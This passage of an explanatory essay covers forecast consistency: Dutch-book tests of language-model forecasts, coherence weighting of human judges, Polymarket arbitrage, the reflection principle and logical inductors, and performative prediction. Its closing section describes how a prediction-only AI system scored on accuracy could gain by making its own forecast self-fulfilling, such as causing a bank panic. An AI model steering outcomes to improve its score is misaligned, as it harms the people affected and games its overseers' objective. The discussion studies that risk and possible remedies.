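| Two wordings of a question get the same answer | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| "A or B" fits the forecasts for A and B | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| A, times B given A, equals "A and B" | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The 0.92 is the highest of ten results from a small group of forecasters. Better models may also simply be better at both forecasting and staying consistent. For comparison, Paleka and colleagues correlated the Brier scores with the models' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, and found correlations of 0.55 and 0.38, not far below those for the combined arbitrage measure. A second measure, which compares inconsistencies with the random variation expected of a forecaster who samples possible futures, correlated more strongly with the Brier scores, at 0.85 and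 0.66.

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) found a closer relationship in 15 newer models. They showed each model a stock's last 60 daily returns and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in each of 14 overlapping ranges. They did this for 100 combinations of stock and date, then computed the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee with total stakes of $1.

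In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise, and 0.8167 to the range that covers both. A bettor can buy a third of a share in the fall and in the rise, and sell a third of a share in the combined range, for a sure profit of about 1.1 cents. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents against the most consistent model, GPT-OSS-120B, to 20 cents against the least consistent, Mistral Small 3.2. The models' Brier scores only ranged from 0.197 to 0.216, but ranking the models by Brier score gave a very similar order to ranking them by guaranteed profit, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

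Part of this correlation could come from memory. Some of the models were trained on data from after the test dates, so they might have seen the returns they had to predict. A model that remembered every outcome would be perfectly consistent and perfectly accurate. GPT-OSS-120B came out before the test period, so this problem does not affect its result.

A model's consistency also depends on the prompt. GPT-OSS-120B became less consistent when the prompt included the company's name and a news headline, or an irrelevant remark, such as that the user's phone battery was at 70%. When Andrews and Sarkar asked for all 14 probabilities at once, its inconsistency almost disappeared. This may help explain why *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which groups related outcomes under one event, reports excellent consistency for most of the models it tests. A model can evidently make its probabilities consistent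 when it gives them all together, but this is a different skill from predicting the stock.

### Making forecasts consistent

If inconsistency causes inaccuracy, removing it should improve the forecasts. Paleka and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o mini. Their program asks the model a question and some related ones, finds the consistent forecasts that an arbitrageur would trade towards, and returns the corrected answer to the original question. The corrected forecasts were more consistent on the checks the program used, but not reliably on other checks, and they were not reliably more accurate.

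This is consistent with the theorem that every incoherent forecast has a coherent one that is sure to score better, because the theorem is about the total score for all the related questions, and the score for one of them can get worse. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model gives a candidate a 0.40 chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 0.50 chance of winning by at least 5%. The second outcome cannot be more likely than the first, and the smallest correction sets both forecasts to 0.45. If the true probabilities are 0.40 and 0.30, the total squared error falls from 0.040 to 0.025, but the first forecast, which was exactly right, is now wrong. We can infer from the inconsistency that at least one forecast is mistaken, but not which one.

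Yuan and colleagues tried to use a model's reasoning to correct its inconsistent forecasts. GPT-5.1, with web search, forecast each question and several related ones and gave its reasons. A smaller language model then read these forecasts and reasons and produced new probabilities. Its training rewarded accuracy on about a year of past questions and penalized inconsistency and large departures from the original forecasts. On 1,587 questions published between May and July 2026, the new forecasts lowered the Brier score by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138, and removed most of the inconsistency.

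The table compares this method with simpler ones. Inconsistency here means that the probabilities don't add up to 1 even though exactly one of the outcomes must happen.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% |
| Training without the consistency penalty | −9.7% | −52% |
| Training without GPT-5.1's reasons | −2.7% | −82% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts | −6.6% | −42% |
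| Smallest correction that makes forecasts consistent | −2.8% | −100% |
| Asking GPT-5.1 to make its forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% |

The two methods that made the forecasts perfectly consistent either did little for accuracy or harmed it. Removing the consistency penalty from the training did not reduce the gain in accuracy, and the difference between −9.3% and −9.7% is well within chance. Removing the reasons left the forecasts almost as consistent but eliminated most of the gain. The related questions mattered little for accuracy, since the Brier score still fell by 8.9% when the smaller model read ten separate forecasts of the same question instead.

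These results suggest that the gain came from training on outcomes and from the evidence in the reasons, and that consistency was partly a by-product. Training for accuracy without a consistency penalty removed about half of the inconsistency. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) mentions a similar result from 2025, in which training a model on the outcomes of its forecasts reduced the arbitrage against it, although the training did not target consistency. So consistency and accuracy may be correlated partly because learning to predict well makes forecasts more consistent. But Yuan and colleagues tested only one forecasting system on one benchmark.

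### Weighting human judges

Inconsistency can still help us decide whom to trust. Suppose one forecaster gives A a probability of 0.80 and not-A 0.20, while another gives them 0.50 and 0.70. The smallest correction that makes the second forecaster's probabilities add up to 1 changes them to 0.40 and 0.60. A simple average of the two forecasts for A is then 0.60. If we give the coherent forecaster three times as much weight, the average is 0.70. This is a better forecast if A happens and a worse one if it does not, so the weighting helps only if coherent forecasters are usually more accurate.

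Forecasters who are harder to exploit do seem to predict better. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (Predd et al., 2008) examined how to average forecasts from experts who are often incoherent and don't answer every question. Giving more weight to the more coherent experts made the group's forecasts of sports and economic events more accurate. *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (Karvetski, Olson et al., 2013) extended the approach by using several related forecasts from each person to improve the group's probability for a single event.

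The largest test used nearly half a million probability estimates from about 16,000 people on events related to the 2008 US presidential election. In *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, Wang and colleagues (2011) compared two ways of combining these estimates into one coherent set. One treated all judges equally, and the other gave more weight to judges who seemed more credible, based partly on how coherent their estimates were. The weighted forecasts were significantly more accurate. Both sets were coherent, so the improvement must have come from the weighting rather than from enforcing coherence.

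Enforcing coherence may also help human judges. *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* (Fan et al., 2019) describes earlier research as showing benefits both from correcting people's probabilities to make them coherent and from weighting the judges. The correction may work partly like averaging. Someone who gives A a probability of 0.50 and not-A 0.70 has in effect estimated the probability of A twice, as 0.50 and 0.30, and the corrected value, 0.40, is their average. Averaging ten forecasts of the same question also improved GPT-5.1's accuracy.

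Coherence weighting has the advantage of requiring no record of past forecasts, but it relies on judges answering without trying to look coherent. A judge who knew how the weights worked could earn full weight by subtracting the probability that each event will happen from 1 to get the probability that it won't, without learning anything about the events.

### Arbitrage on Polymarket

On Polymarket, a large prediction market, people trade Yes and No shares in each question. A Yes share and a No share in the same question are together worth $1. Some events have several questions, such as one for each candidate in an election, and exactly one of them can resolve to Yes.

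In *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025) studied 17,218 questions from markets that resolved between April 2024 and April 2025. They found arbitrage between Yes and No shares in 7,051 of those questions, and between questions about the same event in 662 of 1,578 events. They estimate that traders made $39.6 million from arbitrage, of which only about $95,000 came from logical links between separate markets, such as one on who would win an election and another on the margin.

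The total may be too high, because Saguillo and colleagues count a user's purchases within about an hour as parts of one trade. Suppose someone buys a Yes share for 40 cents, good news arrives, and 50 minutes later they buy a No share for 30 cents. This looks like a risk-free gain of 30 cents, but the two prices were never available at the same time.

For events with several linked questions, Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, estimate a profit of only $1.12 million from those listed through December 2025. The earlier estimate for this type of event was about $29 million. For nearly all of their total, they count shares only if a trader acquired them no more than about ten seconds before converting them into other holdings of equal value.

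Polymarket's rules for exchanging shares help to explain why some arbitrage lasts. If exactly one of A, B and C will win, a No share in A and a No share in B together pay $2 if C wins and $1 otherwise. That equals $1 plus a Yes share in C, and Polymarket lets traders exchange the two No shares for that immediately. It doesn't offer the reverse exchange, so traders who would need it to profit from a mispricing usually have to wait for the event to resolve. In a sample of order books from April and May 2026, Gebele and colleagues found this kind of mispricing much more often than the kind traders can profit from through the immediate exchange. Whether arbitrage lasts therefore seems to depend partly on how long traders must tie up their money, which has little to do with how well they can predict the event.

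Neither study compares prices with outcomes, so neither shows whether markets with more arbitrage are less well calibrated. But lasting arbitrage does imply some bias. If Yes and No both cost 60 cents in many markets, each pair costs 20 cents more than the $1 it pays out, so at least one of the two prices must be at least 10 cents too high on average. A small gap guarantees only a small bias. If both cost 49 cents and half the events happen, a trader who buys both makes a sure profit of 2 cents, although each price is wrong by only 1 cent.

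But prices without arbitrage can still be badly calibrated, and arbitrageurs who look only for sure profits would leave them alone.

### Bets that learn from outcomes

Unlike these consistency checks, the logical induction criterion also rules out coherent forecasters who keep missing a pattern that an efficiently computable trader could exploit.

Yuan and colleagues' results show how much a trader of this kind might gain. An improvement in the Brier score is also the profit from a bet, so the trader could use their trained model to bet against GPT-5.1's original forecasts. By buying or selling shares in proportion to the model's disagreement with each forecast, the trader would gain at least 1.4 cents per question on average, with the benchmark's two types of question weighted equally. The trader would still gain at least 1 cent per question against the forecasts that the smallest correction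 had made perfectly consistent, even though no arbitrageur could make a sure profit from those forecasts by using the same logical links.

A test on 1,587 questions cannot show that such profits would continue forever, as the criterion requires for exploitation. But it shows that forecasts can pass every consistency check in a study and still contain errors that another program can learn to predict. Finding those errors required about a year of questions with known answers, so this stronger test lacks the main practical advantage of consistency checks, which can be run before the outcomes are known.

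## Should a reasoner trust its own later beliefs?

A reasoner has good reason to trust its later beliefs if it expects them to come from more evidence or more thought, but not if it expects something to corrupt them. The reflection principle requires a reasoner's present probabilities to equal its present expectation of its future probabilities, with no exception for expected corruption. Suppose a forecaster will read a new weather report on Friday, and thinks it equally likely that her probability of rain on Saturday will then be 0.80 or 0.30. Her probability today should be 0.55, the average of the two.

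The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed the principle in 1984, in a form that concerns what a reasoner believes on the supposition that it will later give A some probability *r*:

P(A now, supposing that P(A later) = *r*) = *r*.

Averaging over the possible values of *r* gives the first version, which the statistician Michael Goldstein had derived a year earlier. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) describes people who satisfy van Fraassen's condition as treating their future selves as experts.

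### A Dutch book across time

Van Fraassen argued for the principle with a Dutch book whose bets are spread over time. Suppose that on Monday a reasoner sees a 0.50 chance that its Friday price for rain on Saturday will be 0.80. Supposing that it will be 0.80, the reasoner gives rain a probability of only 0.60, where the principle requires 0.80. A bookmaker can then make three bets:

1. On Monday, the bookmaker pays 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it rains. If the Friday price is not 0.80, the bet is off and the bookmaker gets the 60 cents back.
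2. Also on Monday, the bookmaker sells the reasoner a fifth of a share in "the Friday price will be 0.80" for 10 cents.
3. On Friday, if the price is 0.80, the bookmaker sells the reasoner a share in rain for 80 cents.

The table shows the bookmaker's gains.

| | Friday price 0.80, rain | Friday price 0.80, no rain | Any other Friday price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | $0.40 | −$0.60 | $0 |
| Bet 2 | −$0.10 | −$0.10 | $0.10 |
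| Bet 3 | −$0.20 | $0.80 | No bet |
| Total | $0.10 | $0.10 | $0.10 |

The bookmaker in effect buys rain at 60 cents and sells it at 80, and the second bet makes the gain equal in both cases. If the reasoner's conditional price had been above 0.80, the bookmaker would have taken the other side of each bet.

The same three bets had already appeared in an argument for conditionalization that David Lewis devised and Paul Teller published in 1973. Conditionalization is the rule that after learning E, a reasoner's probability for A should be its earlier probability for A given E. Replacing "the Friday price will be 0.80" with "the barometer will fall" gives their version. If the reasoner prices rain at 0.60 given a fall, but would price it at 0.80 after seeing one, the bookmaker again gains 10 cents whatever happens, as long as he knows beforehand how the reasoner will respond to the barometer.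 Briggs also assumes that exactly one of the possible pieces of evidence will arrive and that the reasoner cannot mistake which one it is.

### Drugs and forgotten dinners

According to Rescorla's *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, most philosophers find the reflection principle implausible. In David Christensen's 1991 example, you are certain to take a drug called LSQ, which makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. The principle requires you to be 99% confident now that you can fly. William Talbott's example from the same year involves only ordinary forgetting. You are eating spaghetti tonight, but you know that you will eventually forget this dinner and remember only that you have spaghetti for one dinner in ten. The principle requires your current probability that you are eating spaghetti to be 0.10, even though the plate is in front of you.

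Sometimes you can partly trust your later self. In an example by Patrick Maher, you are 90% sure that your friend Persi, a magician, knows how a fair coin landed. Persi is so persuasive that if he reports heads, you will become certain of heads. If you suppose today that this will happen, you should give heads a probability of 0.95, whereas the principle would require 1. The figure is 0.95 because Persi is 90% likely to know, and a guess would be right half the time.

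A bookmaker can still profit from the person who is about to take LSQ. He buys a bet on flying from them for a tenth of a cent today and sells it back for 99 cents tomorrow. Raising today's price to 99 cents would stop this bookmaker, but then anyone could sell the person that bet today and keep the 99 cents. In this case, preventing a sure loss across time makes today's belief much less accurate.

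Christensen concluded that people aren't shown to be irrational just because a bookmaker can exploit differences between their beliefs at different times. Suppose a wife values a $1 bet on rain at 80 cents and her husband values it at 60 cents. A bookmaker can buy the bet from him and sell it to her, making 20 cents whether or not it rains. Neither spouse is irrational, since two people are allowed to disagree. Christensen thinks one person's beliefs at different times may disagree in the same way.

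Briggs replies that this goes too far. People could not draw inferences or carry out plans if their earlier and later beliefs fitted together no better than the beliefs of two strangers. A reasoner may change its mind, but it shouldn't adopt a policy for doing so that makes no sense given what it now believes. This seems right, and it is why Briggs accepts the Lewis–Teller argument but rejects van Fraassen's.

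### Incoherence and self-doubt

Briggs separates Dutch books that reveal incoherence from those that reveal only self-doubt. Someone who believes both A and not-A is incoherent, because no possible world makes both beliefs true. But someone who only believes that they hold both beliefs may be coherent, since people do sometimes contradict themselves, and their doubt about their own consistency may be justified.

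Briggs tells the two kinds of book apart by taking the bets that a reasoner's actual beliefs support and working out how they would turn out in other possible worlds, including worlds where the reasoner believes something else. Suppose the Friday price in the rain example is 0.30, so the bookmaker makes only the first two bets. In a world where the Friday price was 0.80 and no rain fell, he would lose 70 cents on these two bets. The third bet would have prevented this loss, but the reasoner's actual beliefs never supported it. Because the reasoner comes out ahead in some possible world, the book reveals only self-doubt.

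In the barometer case, Briggs considers only worlds that agree with the evidence the reasoner received. If the barometer fell, all three bets stand and the reasoner loses 10 cents in every such world. If it did not fall, the second bet alone costs the reasoner 10 cents. Briggs therefore concludes that this book reveals incoherence.

Much of the contrast comes from holding the evidence fixed while letting the reasoner's beliefs vary. If we also held the Friday price fixed, the first book would produce a loss in every world too. Anna Mahtani has a different objection in *Diachronic Dutch Books*: she argues that the test of coherence is too strict and counts some cases of mere self-doubt as incoherence. In *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* (2014), she proposes another interpretation of Dutch book arguments, under which the argument for reflection fails and the one for conditionalization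 remains open to dispute.

Briggs's positive proposal, Qualified Reflection, does not depend on the test. It requires people to follow van Fraassen's principle only if they are certain that they will conditionalize on true evidence. Suppose the forecaster could receive any one of three weather reports, which would lead her to probabilities of rain of 0.80, 0.80 and 0.30. If she conditionalizes, these are already her probabilities of rain given each report. So if she supposes that she will end up at 0.80, she is supposing that one of the first two reports will arrive, and her probability of rain is 0.80 given either one.

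This gives a sensible answer to one of the supposed counterexamples. A scientist at a small university believes she has made a great discovery, but she knows that most scientists in her position find good reason to doubt theirs within three months. Luc Bovens, who proposed a version of the case, thought she should not lower her confidence until the evidence arrives. Briggs thinks she should lower it now, provided she expects the later evidence to be true and not misleading, because a high chance of finding good evidence against a claim is already a reason to doubt it.

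For people who aren't certain to conditionalize, Briggs subtracts a correction *D*, the amount by which they expect the later probability *r* to exceed what their evidence will support:

P(A now, supposing that P(A later) = *r*) = *r* − *D*.

In Persi's case, *D* is 0.05. For LSQ it is 0.99 minus your present probability that you can fly, so foreseeing the drug's effect doesn't change that probability. If you expect to err equally in both directions, *D* can still be zero. The formula is always true because it follows from the laws of probability, but nobody can use it without first judging how reliable their later beliefs will be.

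Van Fraassen (1995) answered critics who had mostly used examples like Ulysses, who foresaw losing his judgment when he heard the sirens. He defended a more general principle without relying on Dutch books. Under this principle, a person's present opinion must lie within the range of opinions they might later hold. For someone certain to take LSQ, that range contains only 0.99, so defending the general principle also requires some reason not to count the drugged belief as an opinion.

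### What logical inductors achieve

A bounded reasoner rarely meets Briggs's condition, because it often changes a price after running a longer calculation, without observing anything new to conditionalize on. Garrabrant and colleagues nevertheless prove that a logical inductor comes to satisfy approximate versions of the reflection principle.

A program computes a logical inductor's prices, so ordinary sentences can describe its later prices, and the inductor can have expectations about them. For a quantity *X* between 0 and 1, its expectation on day *n* is the average price of the *n* sentences "*X* is greater than 0", "*X* is greater than 1/*n*", and so on up to (*n* − 1)/*n*. On day 4, for example, prices of 1.00, 0.80, 0.50 and 0.10 give an expectation of 0.60.

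Let A be sentence *n* in a sequence that an efficient program can list, and let *m* be a later day that depends on *n*, such as *n* + 1 or 10ⁿ. Write Pₙ for a price on day *n* and Eₙ for an expectation on day *n*. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the difference

Pₙ(A) − Eₙ[Pₘ(A)]

tends to zero as *n* grows. They call this result "no expected net update". It is an approximate form of Goldstein's version, and a similar theorem covers expectations of other quantities. A logical inductor therefore can't go on pricing sentences at 0.40 while expecting to price them at 0.60 later.

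If a share in A cost 40 cents and a contract paying A's price on day *m* cost 60 cents, a trader could buy the share and sell the contract. The trader can assemble this contract from shares in sentences about that price. On day *m* it sells its share in A at the market price, which equals what it owes on the contract, and keeps the 20-cent difference. To limit its risk, it waits for the deductive process to publish that price before trading again. The theorem requires that a program can compute *m* in time polynomial in *m*, so an efficient trader can recognize the day when it arrives.

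The self-trust theorem is closer to van Fraassen's original condition. Roughly, if a logical inductor supposes that it will later price A above *p*, then it already gives A a probability of at least *p*. To state this exactly, let *w* be a weight that is 0 if the price on day *m* is *p* or less, rises steadily as the price goes from *p* to *p* + δ, and is 1 above that. Let A count as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The theorem guarantees that

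Eₙ[A × *w*] ≥ *p* × Eₙ[*w*],

up to an error that shrinks to zero as *n* grows. The margin δ can shrink too.

Suppose *p* is 0.95 and the inductor prices A at 0.30 today, but expects *w* to be 0.20, so it assigns roughly a 20% chance to later becoming nearly sure of A. A contract that pays *w* dollars if A is true must then be worth at least 0.95 × 0.20, or 19 cents. Dividing by 0.20 shows that the inductor's present probability for A, given that its later price will exceed 0.95, is at least about 0.95. The inductor can therefore expect to be right if it becomes nearly sure of A, even though it considers A probably false today.

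If the contract kept selling for only 14 cents, a trader could profit with nearly the same three bets as van Fraassen's bookmaker. The trader buys the contract for 14 cents and sells, for 19 cents, 0.95 of a second contract that pays *w* dollars whether or not A is true. If the later price of A is 0.95 or less, neither contract pays, and the trader keeps 5 cents. If the later price is 0.97 and δ is 0.01, *w* is 1, so the trader sells a share in A for 97 cents and owes 95 cents on the second contract. If A is true, the dollar from the first contract covers the dollar owed on the share. Either way, the trader ends up 7 cents ahead and can repeat this forever.

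The weight rises gradually because a sharp threshold would make the theorem false. A sentence can refer to its own later price, for example "this sentence's price on day *m* will be below 0.50". That sentence is false whenever its price on day *m* is 0.50 or higher, so trusting a price of exactly 0.50 would be a mistake. With a gradual rise, prices barely above 0.50 get almost no weight.

### Trust without conditionalization

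In 2021 Kevin Dorst and four co-authors proposed a condition called total trust, which has almost the same form as the self-trust theorem. You totally trust an expert when, for every quantity and threshold *t*, if you learned that the expert's estimate was at least *t*, you would also estimate the quantity at *t* or more. They proved that this is equivalent to preferring the expert's opinions to your own as a guide to any decision.

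Total trust, unlike reflection, can apply to experts who are unsure of their own opinions. Suppose you learn an expert's complete list of probabilities and adopt them all, as reflection requires. If the expert was only 90% sure that this was her list, you would have to be only 90% sure of it too, even though you have just learned it. This difference matters for logical inductors, which never have perfect information about their own prices.

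Garrabrant and colleagues prove an approximate counterpart of total trust for quantities as well as sentences. In their example, an inductor estimates the value of a bundle of goods. If it supposes that it will later value the bundle above 70 cents, its present estimate under that supposition is at least about 70 cents, because it is roughly the average of the later estimates the inductor expects in those cases. But Dorst and his co-authors' result about decisions requires exact trust in later estimates of every quantity. A logical inductor's trust is approximate and improves only over a sequence of questions, so it doesn't follow that the inductor should leave any particular decision to its later self.

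These theorems also separate trust in one's later beliefs from conditionalization. Richard Jeffrey, who developed a more permissive theory of belief change, gave the example of someone who glimpses a cloth by candlelight. The glimpse may raise their probability that the cloth is green from 0.30 to 0.70 without making them certain of any sentence that describes what they saw. The Lewis–Teller argument does not cover this change because it requires the person to learn some evidence for certain. Abram Demski's 2020 essay *Radical Probabilism* defends Jeffrey's view that people can rationally change their beliefs without conditionalization.

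A logical inductor's prices often change without any single sentence describing what it has learned. In the program that Garrabrant and colleagues construct, for example, a price may rise because the traders who were selling have run out of money. For Briggs, trust in one's later beliefs depends on expecting to conditionalize. A logical inductor comes to trust its later prices without conditionalizing, because traders could profit from any predictable changes in them.

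### A corrupted future self

The trader can profit only by trading with the same reasoner on both days. The theorems therefore hold only if the later prices belong to the same unexploitable sequence as the earlier ones, which excludes the cases that make self-trust hard.

Suppose someone will set all of a logical inductor's prices to 0.99 on day 1,000. The reasoner is still a logical inductor, since the criterion allows any finite number of bad days, but the theorems do not determine whether its earlier prices will take the tampering into account. If the tampering happens every thousandth day, a trader can sell "1 + 1 = 3" for 99 cents each time. The reasoner is then exploitable, so the theorems no longer apply to it.

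Regular forgetting has the same effect. If a reasoner prices each night's dinner correctly, but its price falls back to 0.10 after the deductive process has published what the dinner was, a trader can buy at 10 cents and make 90 cents every time. A logical inductor avoids this because the published list only grows. A real machine with fixed memory may have to discard some knowledge, so it cannot assume that its later beliefs will be better informed.

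Even an uncorrupted later self may be wrong. If the deductive process never settles a sentence, its price may stay near 0.80 permanently. Today's price and the expected later price will then agree, whether or not the sentence is true. If the process publishes readings from a faulty thermometer, the inductor will trust later prices that repeat the thermometer's errors.

A reasoner that suspects its later self needs an outside check on that self's beliefs. A second logical inductor could provide one by treating the tampered machine's prices as data. If the deductive process published those prices and whether each sentence is true soon enough, the second inductor could learn how often sentences that the machine prices at 0.99 are true. If half of them were, and no efficient method could tell which, the second inductor would learn to price such sentences at about 0.50.

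## What happens when the forecast changes the outcome?

When a forecast affects the outcome it predicts, there may be several correct forecasts or none. A simple example is a sentence that is true exactly when its own price today is below 80 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues construct one such sentence for each day, using Gödel's method for making sentences refer to themselves.

### A sentence about its own price

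No price for this sentence is right. If the reasoner prices it at 79 cents, the sentence is true, so a share is worth $1 and the price is 21 cents too low. At 80 cents or more, the sentence is false, so a share is worth nothing.

To profit at every price, a trader would have to jump from buying to selling at exactly 80 cents, like the gambler in Dawid's example. The logical induction criterion allows only traders whose orders change continuously with the price, so the reasoner can still find a price at which such a trader makes no bet.

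Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of each day's sentence tends to 0.80 as the days go on, or to *p* if the threshold is some other rational number *p* between 0 and 1. They call this result paradox resistance. It holds because a trader could otherwise exploit the prices. If the price kept falling below 75 cents, every sentence at such a price would be true, so a trader could buy it, wait for the deductive process to publish the answer, and gain about 25 cents or more each time. If the price kept rising above 85 cents, a trader could sell and gain even more.

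The price can't stay at exactly 80 cents either, because every sentence would then be false and a trader who always sold would gain 80 cents a share. If the price always stayed just below 80 cents, every sentence would be true and a trader who always bought would gain about 20 cents a share. At prices near 80 cents, a trader who always sells breaks even only if about four in five of the sentences are true. The theorem of recurring unbiasedness implies that if the share of true sentences converges, it converges to 80%.

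Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a friend with a brain scanner that reads your exact degrees of belief. The friend asks how likely it is that at 10 a.m. tomorrow you will give this very claim a probability below 80%. If you are nearly sure the claim is true, your probability is above 80%, which would make the claim false, so you should lower your probability. If you are fairly sure the claim is false, your probability is below 80%, which would make the claim true, so you should raise your probability. By 10 a.m. your probability is so close to 80% that you cannot tell whether the scanner will show it to be below 80%.

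### Knowing one's own prices

A logical inductor also learns its own current prices. Suppose an efficient program can list a sequence of sentences, and the claim is that the price of sentence *n* on day *n* lies between two numbers *a* and *b*. By the introspection theorem, the inductor becomes nearly sure that the claim is true when the price is inside the range by at least a small margin, and nearly sure that it is false when the price is outside by at least that margin. The margin can shrink as fast as an efficient program can write it out, for example as 2⁻ⁿ.

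This theorem implies that on every late enough day n, the price of the paradoxical sentence is within 2⁻ⁿ of 0.80. Suppose the price were more than 2⁻ⁿ below 0.80. The inductor would then assign a probability near 1 to the price being below 0.80. The paradoxical sentence is equivalent to that statement, so its price would also have to be near 1, which is a contradiction. A price more than 2⁻ⁿ above 0.80 leads to a similar contradiction. The inductor can therefore determine that the price is about 0.80, but not which side of 0.80 it is on.

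Each of these sentences is either true or false, and anyone with enough computing power can find out which by calculating that day's price exactly. The answer "about 80%" correctly gives how often the sentences are true. No efficient method can pick out days on which the price is too high or too low on average.

A price of about 0.80 isn't the most accurate answer, however. If the sentence is true on 80% of days, that price has a Brier score of 0.04 on those days and 0.64 on the others, averaging 0.16. A reasoner who always set the price at 0.799 would make the sentence true every day and get a better score of about 0.04. But a trader could gain about 20 cents each day by buying a share from this reasoner.

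### Three forecasts of a bank run

Forecasts can also affect events outside mathematics. Suppose a newspaper publishes the probability of a run on a bank, in which many depositors withdraw their money at once. If the forecast is below 0.3, few readers worry and the chance of a run is 0.05. If it is above 0.7, readers hurry to withdraw their savings and the chance is 0.95. In between, the chance rises steadily from 0.05 to 0.95. The table shows what happens when a trader buys one share in "there will be a run" at the forecast price.

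| Forecast | Chance of a run | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | $0 |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | −$0.15 |
| 0.40 | 0.275 | −$0.125 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | $0 |
| 0.60 | 0.725 | $0.125 |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | $0.15 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | $0 |

The forecasts of 0.05, 0.50 and 0.95 are self-fulfilling, meaning that each equals the probability of a run once it has been announced. A forecaster who always announced one of them would be calibrated, and even a trader who knew exactly how depositors respond could not expect to profit by betting against it. But among 100 such banks, the first forecast leads to about 5 runs, the second to about 50 and the third to about 95. The logical induction criterion rules out settling on any other forecast, but it does not determine which of these three the forecaster settles on.

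The result may depend on the forecaster's first forecast. Suppose it starts at 0.49 and each month sets its forecast to last month's frequency of runs. Its next five forecasts are about 0.48, 0.45, 0.39, 0.24 and 0.05. If it starts at 0.51, it reaches 0.95 in the same number of steps.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, recounts that Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can make it false. In 1954 Herbert Simon and, separately, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani replied with fixed-point theorems. If the chance of an event varies continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast is self-fulfilling. For the same reason, if a gambler's stakes vary continuously with the forecaster's price, the forecaster can set a price at which the gambler cannot gain.

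### Stable and optimal forecasts

Machine learning researchers call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) distinguish two goals for such predictions. A prediction is stable if no other prediction would score better on the outcomes that the first one produces. It is optimal if it scores best when each prediction is judged on the outcomes it would itself produce.

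In their example, a biased coin's chance of landing heads depends partly on the forecast. Suppose that chance is 0.6 + 0.2*p* when the forecast is *p*. The stable forecast is then 0.75, because it makes the chance 0.75. A forecaster can find it by retraining, which means repeatedly fitting the forecast to the latest outcomes. Starting from 0.70, the forecast moves to 0.74, then 0.748, and so on towards 0.75. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the measure of error is suitably curved and outcomes do not respond too strongly to the forecast. Retraining fails near 0.50 in the bank example, where raising the forecast by one percentage point raises the chance of a run by 2.25 points.

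The optimal forecast for the coin is different.

| | Forecast | Chance of heads | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.833 | 0.767 | 0.1833 |

The optimal forecast scores better even though it is wrong by nearly 7 percentage points. It is also exploitable, since a trader who sells at that price gains nearly 7 cents a share on average.

The reason is that the expected Brier score has two parts. If the chance of the event is *r*, a forecast of *p* has the expected score

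(*p* − *r*)² + *r*(1 − *r*).

The first term is the forecaster's error, and the second is how unpredictable the event is. Usually a forecaster can reduce only the first term, so honesty is best. If the forecast affects *r*, the forecaster can also reduce the second term by making the event more certain. For example, moving the coin forecast from 0.75 to 0.76 raises the chance to 0.752. This adds only about 0.00006 to the first term, because the error is squared, but subtracts about 0.001 from the second.

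Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that this problem can arise under every strictly proper scoring rule, including the Brier score. For each rule, there are cases where only one forecast is self-fulfilling but another gets a better expected score. Under fairly mild assumptions about how outcomes respond to forecasts, a self-fulfilling forecast strictly between 0 and 1 almost never gets the best expected score. The bank example is an exception because the chance of a run stays constant around forecasts of 0.05 and 0.95, so exaggerating slightly doesn't change it.

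Oesterheld and colleagues also give an upper bound on the error of the best-scoring forecast. For the Brier score and a yes-or-no question, if changing the forecast by one point changes the chance by at most *L* points, the error is at most *L* times the forecast's distance from 0.5. In the coin example, this bound is 0.2 × 0.333, or 0.067, which equals the error in the table.

For yes-or-no questions, other scoring rules can make the error arbitrarily small, but they make the stakes extremely uneven. Suppose *L* is 1 and the error must be at most one percentage point. Under the rule that Oesterheld and colleagues use in their proof, a mistake near a forecast of 2/3 would be penalized about 4,000 times as heavily as the same mistake near 1/2. They prove that under every rule with such a guarantee, the stakes become exponentially more uneven as the permitted error shrinks. With three or more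 possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

Accuracy scores can also favour one self-fulfilling forecast over another merely because it makes the outcome more predictable. In the bank example, forecasts of 0.05 and 0.95 both have an expected Brier score of 0.0475, while 0.50 has a worse 0.25. If panic made a run 97% likely instead of 95%, announcing 0.97 would score 0.029. A forecaster who cared only about accuracy would then do best by causing the panic.

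Oesterheld and colleagues worry about this because some researchers have proposed building AI systems that only make predictions, in the hope that they would be safer than systems that act. They suggest training methods that lead to self-fulfilling forecasts without rewarding the system for choosing one over another. A prediction market with many small traders has a similar effect, because a trader who can barely move the price gains almost nothing by trying to influence the event. Such methods remove the incentive to cause a panic, but they can still reach a forecast that causes one, because accidents such as the starting point determine which self-fulfilling forecast they reach.

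### Calibrated and inaccurate

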